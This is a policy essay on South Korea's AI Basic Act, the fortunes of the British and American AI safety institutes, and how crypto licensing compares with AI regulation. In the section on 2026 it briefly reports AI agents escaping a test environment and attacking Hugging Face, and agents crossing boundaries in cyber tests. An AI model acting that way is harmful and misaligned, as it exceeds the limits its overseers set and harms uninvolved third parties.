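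The Korean law's duties for powerful models apply to "high-performance" AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes this category as tied partly to a training threshold of 10^26 operations. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and monitor and respond to accidents. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, only the EU and Korea base a duty on a property of the model itself. Unlike the EU's code, the Korean law does not name any catastrophic risk, such as loss of control.

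*The Law of Stop* (2026) highlights the power of South Korea's Minister of Science and ICT to order a firm to cease or correct a violation. An operator of high-impact AI without the required safeguards could therefore have to withdraw its service until it added them. This is the Korean Act's strongest power, because the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A firm that neglects its safety duties risks a fine only if it then disobeys the minister's order. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

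### A year without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government suspended fines and investigations until at least January 2027, so nobody has paid a fine under the Act. The government can still investigate serious cases such as deaths.

*AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has called the Korean approach a reference case for other regulators. AWS sells AI services in Korea, so it has an obvious interest in a law that puts guidance before punishment.

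In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for a longer pause on penalties. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) reports its complaints that the transparency standard was unclear and that the detailed rules for high-impact AI were still not final. Firms might build systems to meet provisional rules and then have to rebuild them. The federation also argued that further delay would suit the Act's original purpose, which it described as promoting the industry.

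Some of this is the same readiness argument that the EU accepted. Small firms were unprepared when the Act took effect in January 2026. In a survey of 101 start-ups presented that month, only 2% were carrying out a compliance plan. But the survey cannot show whether firms used the following year to prepare, and a pause without penalties gives them little reason to hurry.

So far the promotional half of the Korean law has made more visible progress than the regulatory half. Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 require public bodies to give priority consideration to AI products and services, and provide support for people at a disadvantage in using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The ministry that supervises AI firms is also responsible for developing the industry, much like Malta's digital authority.

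The EU responded to unprepared firms by postponing the duties for high-risk systems. Korea instead imposed its duties for high-impact systems in January 2026, almost two years before the EU's take effect, but firms could expect no fines for violations in the first year. Korea's approach gives officials some early experience of how firms interpret the rules, though the suspension of investigations limits how much they can learn.

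### Did Korea copy the EU?

| | EU AI Act | Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on particular uses | Yes | None |
| Sensitive uses | "High-risk", duties from December 2027 | "High-impact", duties since January 2026 |
| Threshold for powerful models | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations, plus other conditions |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won |
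| Local representative for foreign firms | Yes, for some | Yes, for some |

Korea's high-impact category is the best evidence of copying. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* treats it as equivalent to the EU's high-risk category, and the two lists of sensitive fields overlap. Korean lawmakers had the EU's final text for five months before they voted, and Korea trades heavily with the EU, which is one of the conditions in Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast. Similar duties also help exporters. 이 and 남 (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* that when the EU's powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, people in the Korean industry expected little extra effect at home because Korea already had its own law.

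But hospitals, schools and power plants are obvious places to worry about faulty AI, so any careful legislature might list them. No evidence as strong as New York's copied sentence has come to light, and Das and Guha would want evidence of that sort before inferring diffusion. Korea's threshold for powerful models matches the American figure, not the European one, and its law omits the EU's bans. Korean lawmakers also had their own bills before the Commission published its proposal.

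Korea therefore probably borrowed the EU's way of sorting risky uses and adapted it to a domestic project. Competition better explains what Korea left out. Korean governments want the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and a law with low fines and no bans lets Korea claim to have the world's second comprehensive AI law while burdening its firms little. A publicity motive is less convincing because few people outside the industry were watching at the time of the vote. The January 2027 deadline will give better evidence, because the government will have to either start enforcing the Act or grant the extension that employers want.

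## How the British and American AI safety institutes have fared

An AI safety institute needs money, staff and a minister who wants its results every year, whereas a law stays in force until somebody repeals it. Britain and the United States both announced institutes around the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. Both still exist. By late 2026 the British institute was warning the prime minister that AI might outrun human control, while the American one had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports.

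### Do agencies outlive the enthusiasm that created them?

Anthony Downs's 1972 article described how public concern about an issue fades, but he expected the organisations and programmes that governments create while the issue is prominent to "almost always persist", and often to achieve something after the public has moved on. Peters and Hogwood found that federal organisations were busiest around the peak of public concern, which fits his account of how agencies begin but does not show how long they last or how well they work. In an earlier book, *Policy Dynamics* (1983), Hogwood and Peters argued that governments replace or reorganise old programmes much more often than they end them.

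Two studies of American agencies reached different conclusions about how often agencies survive. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, or 85%, still existed in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended. Part of the gap comes from the samples. Kaufman left out every agency created and abolished between 1923 and 1973, and he counted only bureaus inside established departments, which probably last longer than most. Survival rates also depend on when a merged or reorganised agency stops counting as the same one. That question also applies to the American AI institute, which is on its third name.

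Lewis's result is the better guide to the AI institutes because the institutes are young. He found that agencies were most at risk after political turnover, when people who had not wanted the agency took office. In a later book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), he found that agencies with more protection from presidential control lasted longer. A body that a government creates without legislation has little such protection, and neither AI institute has its own statute.

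Even a law may not be enough to keep an institute open. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain new technologies to its members. A board split equally between the two parties oversaw it, and it produced about 750 studies. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut Congress's own spending stopped funding the office, which saved a little over $20 million a year. Critics complained that its studies took too long to help with votes, and some Republicans had distrusted it since it cast doubt on Ronald Reagan's missile defence plans. Congress never repealed the law that created the office and could reopen it by restoring the money, but members have tried several times without success.

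The Office of Technology Assessment closed after a change of majority in Congress, as Lewis's findings would suggest. It had lasted 23 years, too long for the end of a fashion to explain its closure. The office was also easy to cut because it only advised Congress, no company needed its approval, and few people outside Congress would notice its absence. AI safety institutes have most of the same weaknesses, although AI developers get some use out of their tests.

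### Summits and spending, 2023 to 2025

OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) calls the British institute the first government-backed AI safety body in the world and says it grew out of a Foundation Model Taskforce that had operated since April 2023. At the first summit, at Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and several governments agreed to link their institutes in a network.

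The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, so "safety" had gone from the title within about fifteen months of the first meeting. Vice President JD Vance told attendees he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the closing declaration. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

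Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres, up from about $250 billion the year before. Enthusiasm for AI therefore rose while official attention to its dangers fell. Describing both as a single "AI hype cycle" would hide this difference.

The public does not seem to have lost interest, though Downs's cycle would require it to. Pew Research Center surveys found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Governments changed their emphasis instead, before they had seen much evidence that the risks were smaller. Competition is a likely reason, since a government that hopes to host data centres and AI companies has cause to play down the word "safety" if its rivals are doing so.

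### Britain changes a word and freezes a budget

In January 2025 Britain's Labour government, elected the previous July, released an AI Opportunities Action Plan that barely mentioned safety, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Prime Minister Keir Starmer then skipped the Paris summit. In February the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes a shift from building reliable and ethical AI to fighting AI-based crime and security threats. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse.

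Kyle had earlier told technology executives that a forthcoming AI bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. That would have given it some of the protection that Lewis found useful, but Parliament has never passed such a bill.

The institute's work changed less than its name. In October 2025 a government minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the House of Lords that its subjects were cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and risks from autonomous systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The last category includes the risk of an AI system escaping its developer's control, which was a central concern at the Bletchley summit. The new name may even have helped the institute, since ministers who wanted to attract AI firms could defend spending on "security" more easily than on "safety", a word that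 many in the industry associated with regulation.

Funding fits the same pattern. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million of the £2 billion for the AI action plan. The same package offered up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies. In October the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published a year-by-year plan.

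| Body | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £66m | £60m | £60m | £60m | £60m |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | £184m | £220m | £300m | £300m | £400m |

DSIT (2025) explained that the £60 million a year would "maintain current operations". The department's overall research budget was to grow faster than inflation, and a government agency for speculative research would more than double its spending, but AISI faced a 9% cut followed by a freeze. Ministers evidently wanted to keep AISI but not enlarge it. The figures were only a guide, because the department reserved the right to move money between programmes. Even so, AISI had a four-year plan, made when safety was out of fashion, while its American counterpart depended on annual appropriations.

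The institute kept working through the quiet period. In autumn 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported voluntary projects with the British and American institutes to test and strengthen the companies' safeguards (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). In December AISI published its first report on trends in frontier AI, and the government called its testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body (UK government, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, 2025). Britain also took over coordinating the international network of institutes. AISI had only an interim director, Adam Beaumont, at the time, so Britain had a leadership gap as well as America.

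In July 2026 Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, abolished DSIT, AISI's parent department, which was barely three years old. AISI survived and moved to the Cabinet Office, as part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought DSIT had "made sense" and described most of the reorganisation as a return to earlier arrangements.

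AISI now sits alongside an AI Taskforce under the former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gives the taskforce the job of directing the government's AI strategy, including using AI to boost growth. The same office therefore both promotes and tests AI, as Malta's digital authority does. AISI cannot grant licences or impose fines, so the conflict of interest is smaller, but it could still affect how much the institute says publicly about a company that the taskforce wants to please.

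### Three names in Washington

Joe Biden's administration put the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a branch of the Commerce Department that sets technical standards. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. That June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026), the change moved the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation and came with a wider effort to loosen federal oversight.

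In 2026 the centre took a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This change probably has little to do with its work, since Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. NIST's main AI page, which dates from 2017, has been titled *Super intelligence* since an update in late September.

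The American centre has had serious problems with funding and leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's and half of what Congress saved in 1995 by closing the Office of Technology Assessment. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

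The centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether it is testing fewer models or testing just as many and keeping the results private. Governments have good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as a working method for breaking into software, but the centre could usually publish a summary without those details, as it had before.

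### Closer to the President

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, said in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, in about the same month that it hired and lost a director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous officials but agree on the main point. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions.

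Critics fear that the President's staff could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. If CAISI found, for example, that a model from a company close to the administration could help make a bioweapon, the people responsible for keeping the United States ahead in AI would read the draft. No published case shows them changing a result. The reports stopped before the October plan became public, so the move cannot be the only cause, although White House officials were already helping to manage the centre by then.

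Defenders argue that closeness to the President could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money, and their argument has some force. At NIST the centre had a small budget and little influence, and a White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions on AI were made. Trump has also started to treat AI as his own subject. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that he announced the force in October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

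The centre has become more prominent, but so far its funding has not increased. The arrangement depends on one president's interest, and because the reporting line is informal, nobody is clearly answerable to Congress for the centre's findings.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

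A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress could still refuse to fund it, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment, which was also created by law. An authorisation only sets a ceiling on what Congress may later grant. The unanimous vote is a more encouraging sign, because Republicans voted to keep a body that Biden had founded, and Lewis's work suggests that such bodies are most at risk from the next party in power.

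The industry wanted the centre to survive as well. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may benefit from a federal tester that cannot punish it, since a government test reassures customers. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a draft that would give the centre a legal basis and override many state AI laws, which the largest developers would probably have welcomed.

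### Attention returns in 2026

The revival began in April 2026, when AISI evaluated Claude Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses in software. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). According to The Next Web, alarm over Mythos led Google, Microsoft and xAI to join OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the US Commerce Department test their models before release.

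In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AISI had also documented agents crossing boundaries during its cyber-security tests. In October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told a committee of British MPs that they had left over safety concerns. In November, a cyberattack hit Britain's work and pensions ministry, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI.

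These events were new evidence, so the return of attention was more than a change in mood. Attention to AI safety revived within about eighteen months, while investment was still high, because the technology kept improving and its failures became harder to dismiss.

The two institutes met this moment in very different condition.

| In late 2026 | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Planned money | £60 million a year (about $80 million), plus £120 million announced in October | $10 million a year |
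| Leadership | Two directors | Acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Where it reports | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Commerce Department, and informally the White House |
| Public reports | Continuing | Halted by August |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Its own law | None | None, though a bill has passed a House committee |

A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of the few organisations that had been able to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that by October AISI scientists were testing the newest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government. The US government's involvement suggests that the American centre was still taking part in tests even though it had stopped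 publishing.

Later that month the Treasury added £120 million to AISI's funding (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). That equals half the total in the four-year plan, although the announcement gave no period for the spending. The government had frozen the budget when safety was unfashionable and raised it sharply after a run of incidents, as one would expect from both Downs's theory and Peters and Hogwood's findings. But the institute already had the staff to use the money. If the government had closed AISI in 2025, it would have spent much of 2026 trying to hire people whom AI companies pay far more.

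The clearest sign of AISI's standing is a letter that its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent to Burnham on 29 November. Burnham read two passages aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day and published the whole letter that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) prints the exchange. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. They warned that, without a change of course, AI might improve faster than people could learn to supervise it, though they called this conclusion highly uncertain. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems.

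The letter deserves some caution because an institute gains influence by sounding an alarm, as Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit did when it asked for stricter crypto rules. The letter's hedged wording makes it more credible. Burnham also said that some people in the AI laboratories had told him that intervention was needed.

Burnham responded with a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that serves the public good. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, and Britain will use its own G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Some of this is promotion, including the name, since Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester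 for nine years. But without AISI, the government would have had no standards to offer or tests to share.

The American centre, CAISSI, had a role on paper in the administration's framework for testing models before release. It had access to models from five leading developers and, according to The Next Web, fewer than 200 staff. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. CAISSI was an obvious choice to check whether they kept their promises, but by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the pact. The centre could still test models and brief the White House privately, but it could not easily warn the public and had no permanent leader to argue for it.

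### Testing by invitation

Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. When asked in July 2025 whether it would give AISI statutory powers, the British government replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament). It gave the House of Lords much the same answer that October. Regulation at the point of use suits a hospital's diagnostic software, which a medical regulator can inspect, but it doesn't cover a model that breaks out of its test environment before anyone has started to use it.

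As of August 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still defended the voluntary system but would not rule out a law on testing before release. In October he told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, but he had no legal means of stopping them.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's work but stresses that the institute is not a regulator, and lists ten gaps in the British system. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anything will happen if AISI and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee also found that Britain has no power to halt a release, no independent check on companies' safety claims, and too few controls on models that developers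 use only internally. This last gap matters more as companies use unreleased models to build the next ones.

The argument for the voluntary system is that it has worked so far. Developers gave AISI early access to some of the most capable models in the world, nearly all of them American, and might share less with a body that could punish them. If Britain demanded access, they might also delay releases there, since it is a small part of their market. But the system depends on developers' goodwill, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to cooperate. A law could require access and have another body impose the penalties, as New York's AI law does by leaving the main fines to the attorney general.

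AISI's accountability is also weak. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting the committee requested in July. An arm's-length body set up by its own law would normally have to report to Parliament on a schedule.

Both institutes moved closer to their head of government within a few months of each other, but Burnham published his institute's warning the day after he received it, while the American centre's reports stayed private. Neither country has a rule requiring the government to publish, so the difference comes from the people in charge. Burnham credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding AISI, which suggests it has cross-party support for now. A later prime minister could still move, shrink or close it in a reorganisation like the one that ended DSIT, without asking Parliament to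 repeal anything.

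## Where the crypto comparison holds and where it fails

The table compares seven efforts to regulate crypto or AI and gives the diffusion mechanism that best fits each.

| Case | What prompted it | Mechanism | Who wanted it | Capacity to supervise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta's crypto licence (2018) | The 2017 price boom and a campaign to attract firms | Competition | Ministers and, at first, firms | A small regulator that leaned on private agents | 15 licences by mid-2023; EU law replaced it |
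| Estonia's crypto licence (2017) | An anti-money-laundering reform | Unclear at first; coercion and learning in later reforms | Lawmakers, then mostly foreign applicants | Four supervisory staff in 2018 | Firms fell from 1,234 to 39 |
| Crypto laws in the Bahamas (2020) and Japan (2016) | Bahamas: a wish to attract firms, and FATF standards. Japan: the Mt. Gox loss and outside pressure | Bahamas: competition, coercion. Japan: learning, coercion | Both governments | Bahamas: authority over one FTX company. Japan: a large regulator and a local subsidiary | Bahamas: FTX's collapse, then a new law. Japan: customers withdrew in full |
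| Malta's AI certificate (2019) | A plan to follow up the blockchain campaign | Competition | Ministers | Private auditors | Few certificates or none; now inactive |
| New York's crypto rule (2015) and AI law (2025) | Crypto: the regulator's own inquiry. AI: worry about frontier models | Crypto: none evident. AI: imitation, competition | Crypto: the regulator. AI: legislators | Crypto: an established regulator. AI: a new office, still hiring | Crypto: still enforced. AI: starts in January 2027 |
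| AI laws in the EU and South Korea (2024) | Projects older than ChatGPT, which the boom reshaped | EU: none evident. Korea: imitation, competition | Lawmakers | EU: late standards and authorities. Korea: most investigations suspended | EU: high-risk duties postponed. Korea: no fines before 2027 |
| British and American AI safety institutes (2023) | ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit | Unclear, since the same events prompted both | Heads of government | Tests only with developers' consent | Britain: more money. US: public reports halted |

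In most of these cases, supervision lagged behind the announcement. That lag explains the failures better than publicity does. Malta promoted its crypto licence most heavily and never had to cancel licences in bulk, while Estonia's largest round of cancellations followed a law that began as an anti-money-laundering reform. The crypto regimes failed worst where officials could not refuse weak firms or could not see where customers' money went.

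Japan and New York are partial exceptions. Both put crypto under a large existing regulator and wrote rules about customers' assets, though Japan did so properly only after a second big loss. Estonia is a different kind of exception because it prepared its strictest reform while prices were rising.

Enthusiasm also affected regulation at different stages in the two industries. In crypto, it led firms to apply for licenses and gave some governments a reason to approve them. Few governments license AI developers, so its likely effects in the AI cases were a vetoed bill, postponed duties, suspended fines and a frozen budget. Each of these also had other causes, such as the EU's missing technical standards.

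### Switzerland, Singapore and Dubai

Cases like Estonia's are well documented because mass cancellations and bankruptcies produce court files and evaluators' reports, while licences that work leave few records. A comparison based on the best-known cases will therefore overstate how often promotional licensing fails. Switzerland, Singapore and Dubai all wanted a digital-asset industry, and none appears to have cancelled licences on Estonia's scale.

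Switzerland's experience is the closest to Malta's. *Can the Federal Council's Proposals Reinvigorate the Swiss FinTech and Crypto Sector?* (Staub, 2026) describes the fanfare around the country's "fintech licence", introduced in 2019. Only six companies have obtained it, and two of them are already in liquidation. The licence capped a firm's deposits at 100 million Swiss francs and barred the firm from investing them, which left little room for profit. Many crypto firms could also avoid it by joining a self-regulatory body that oversees only their money-laundering controls. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, licensed the country's first trading venue for blockchain-based assets only in 2025 (FINMA, *Protection*).

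In October 2025 the Swiss government proposed a separate crypto licence, with rules close to those for securities firms, which need 1.5 million francs in capital. Staub, a lawyer, considers this far too strict. Singapore's minimum is the equivalent of about 150,000 francs, and the EU's highest minimum is under 140,000. Staub expects firms to serve Swiss customers from abroad. His complaint suggests the Swiss government has not tried to attract firms by lowering its standards.

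The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has licensed 37 crypto firms out of nearly 300 applicants since 2020, according to Fintech News Singapore. Most of the others failed or withdrew when they realised they could not meet the requirements. When crypto prices crashed in 2022, only six firms held a licence. FST Media reports that the minister Tharman Shanmugaratnam described the effect on Singapore's financial system as very limited.

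MAS has also dealt with firms that are based in Singapore but serve only customers abroad, a type that Estonia and the Bahamas had welcomed. *MAS clarifies position on regulation of digital token service providers* (Goh, 2025) reports that such firms needed a licence from 30 June 2025 and that MAS would "generally" not issue one. MAS said that it could not effectively supervise business conducted elsewhere and that misuse of these firms could damage Singapore's reputation. It knew of very few firms that the rule would affect, so Singapore gave up little by generally refusing licences.

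Yet Singapore also had a failure when the exchange Tokenize Xchange stopped operating in 2025, owing customers an estimated S$266 million (about $207 million), according to Caproasia's *Singapore MAS Chairman Gan Kim Yong on Impact of Ceased Operations* (2025). The exchange had no licence and operated under a temporary exemption for existing firms. Similar exemptions had weakened the Japanese and New York regimes. Transition periods can therefore undermine even a selective regulator.

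Dubai's record is harder to judge. Its crypto regulator, the Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA), approved an FTX company, then revoked the approval in November 2022 after the exchange collapsed. VARA's *Regulatory Notices* contains 29 entries up to June 2026. Most are about unlicensed firms, but at least four are about firms that VARA had approved, including the exchange CoinMENA, which it fined in June 2026.

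VARA fined 19 firms in October 2025, and its *Enforcement Notices* gives a range of 100,000 to 600,000 dirhams (about $27,000 to $163,000). Unlock Blockchain notes that VARA did not disclose the size of its 2026 fines, so outsiders cannot tell whether those fines would deter a large exchange.

### Crypto rules in 28 countries

Dufouleur (2026) offers a wider check in *Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect*, a Banque de France working paper. She recorded when crypto rules took effect in 28 countries, sorted the rules into seven types and counted how many each country had at any time. She compared these counts with the gap between the local price of Bitcoin and its price in US dollars. A small gap suggests that traders can easily move money and coins between markets. The price analysis covers 22 currencies from September 2013 and allows for lasting differences between countries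 and for worldwide shocks in any given week.

Countries with more rules had prices closer to the dollar price, although Dufouleur had suspected that national rules kept markets apart. Payments laws, securities laws and sandboxes were associated with smaller price gaps, while partial bans, mostly on banks' dealings in crypto, were associated with larger ones. In a separate model that distinguished short-run from long-run effects, the rules mattered only in the long run.

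These results are evidence against dismissing crypto rules as mere advertising. But Dufouleur counted laws without measuring how regulators enforced them or how much customers lost. In that count, Estonia's permissive law of 2017 and the reform that later emptied its register could each appear as one more rule. The study also treats the euro area as a single market, which hides the contrast between Malta and Estonia, and it does not cover the Bahamas. Countries whose markets were becoming more open may also have been more willing to write rules.

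### Firms that asked for a rule and firms that did not

Crypto firms sought licences as a credential to reassure customers and banks abroad, whereas most AI safety rules bind developers without their having applied for anything. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says AI companies presented themselves as "pro-regulation" in 2023, but large parts of the industry then fought California's SB 1047. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was essential, and fifteen months later was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision.

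The crypto comparison holds better when an AI scheme gives firms something to show to customers or courts. Malta's certificate did so, but it was worth too little to attract many applicants. According to the AI Now Institute, SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have offered a stronger incentive by letting developers certify their own models as safe and use the certificate to protect themselves against lawsuits. A voluntary test by a government institute could also become a credential if a developer advertised it as proof of safety.

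### Customers and bystanders

Crypto losses fell mainly on customers, who had chosen to deposit money with an exchange. Crypto also harmed others, such as people who paid ransoms to hackers who used the Chatex platform. AI may harm more people who have never used it. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in any test.

Crypto customers who lose money can count their losses, complain to a regulator and file a claim in bankruptcy. A regulator can also protect them in advance by making exchanges keep customers' coins separate from their own, as Japan did. Setting assets aside could not undo an attack on a hospital or an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help. Rules against such harm have to work before it happens, when there are no victims to demand them.

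Governments also have more to lose by upsetting AI companies than crypto companies. Estonia's chief supervisor saw little to lose in shrinking the crypto sector. Staub argues that crypto still matters little to the wider economy or to household savings, but AI matters far more to both. Ramzanali (2026) reports in *After the AI Crash* that five American technology companies expected to spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Seven technology companies that depend on the AI boom made up 35% of the US stock market. An American president who pursued a correction as severe as Estonia's would risk the savings of millions of voters.

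### Who could press a lax AI regulator?

Outside bodies helped tighten crypto rules. Estonian officials feared the FATF's grey list, the Bahamas revised its draft to meet the FATF's standards, and ESMA reviewed Malta's work. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Consults on Proposed Regulations, AML/CFT Notice and Guidelines* (2024) explains that Singapore's rule for firms with only foreign customers also implements an FATF standard. The standard requires each country to regulate the crypto firms created there, to limit regulatory arbitrage.

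Grey-listing is costly for a country, and advice without such a penalty has achieved less. After the failures of FTX and Terra, a crypto-asset meant to hold a steady value, two international bodies of financial regulators issued extensive recommendations. Cambridge Judge Business School reported about two years after those failures that crypto rules were still inconsistent around the world.

No body has comparable influence over AI safety. The international network of institutes can compare methods but cannot penalise a government. The European Commission can fine foreign developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU, though it has no authority over how other governments supervise them. ESMA's review of Malta suggests a useful step that would not require a world regulator, in which officials from several countries could examine how one institute tested a particular model and what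 its government did with the result.

A penalty would be harder to arrange for AI. The grey list works on Malta and Estonia because they depend on larger countries' banks. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and few countries are in a position to cut off either. Some outside pressure now favours weaker rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how the Trump administration threatened to withdraw from international AI agreements and pressed allies to deregulate as well.

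### If AI shares crash

A crash in crypto prices can reduce the danger because fewer people then entrust money to exchanges, but existing AI models would still work after a crash in AI shares. Anyone who had downloaded an open model could keep using it, even if its developer went bankrupt.

The models are also still improving quickly. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, has argued that AI progress is slowing and that safety proposals treat science fiction as fact, but later results contradict the first claim. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3%. The evaluation group METR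 estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Ramzanali describes two kinds of crash. One would mostly hurt the technology sector, like the crash that began in 2000, when the Nasdaq share index fell about 80% and took 15 years to recover. The other would spread through the economy, as in 2008, because companies now borrow heavily to build data centres and much of the lending comes from pension funds and insurers. He cites J.P. Morgan analysts who estimate that the industry will invest $5 trillion over five years and would need $650 billion a year in revenue to justify it.

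Either crash would probably slow the development of new models. Ramzanali expects companies to halt construction, dismiss workers and pause research. Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, thinks progress would continue because investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing power. Safety teams bring in little revenue, so companies might cut them early, leaving fewer people to work on a hazard that could persist.

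After the release of GPT-5 in 2025 disappointed some observers, Leicht also warned that a crash would damage safety advocates even if AI kept advancing. Many advocates had won influence by predicting faster progress than officials expected, and officials might take falling share prices as proof that those predictions were wrong. Rules against catastrophic risks would suffer most, because support for them depends on a belief in rapid progress. Populist attacks on AI would become more attractive. He advised advocates to keep quiet for a while instead of insisting in public that their technical forecasts still held.

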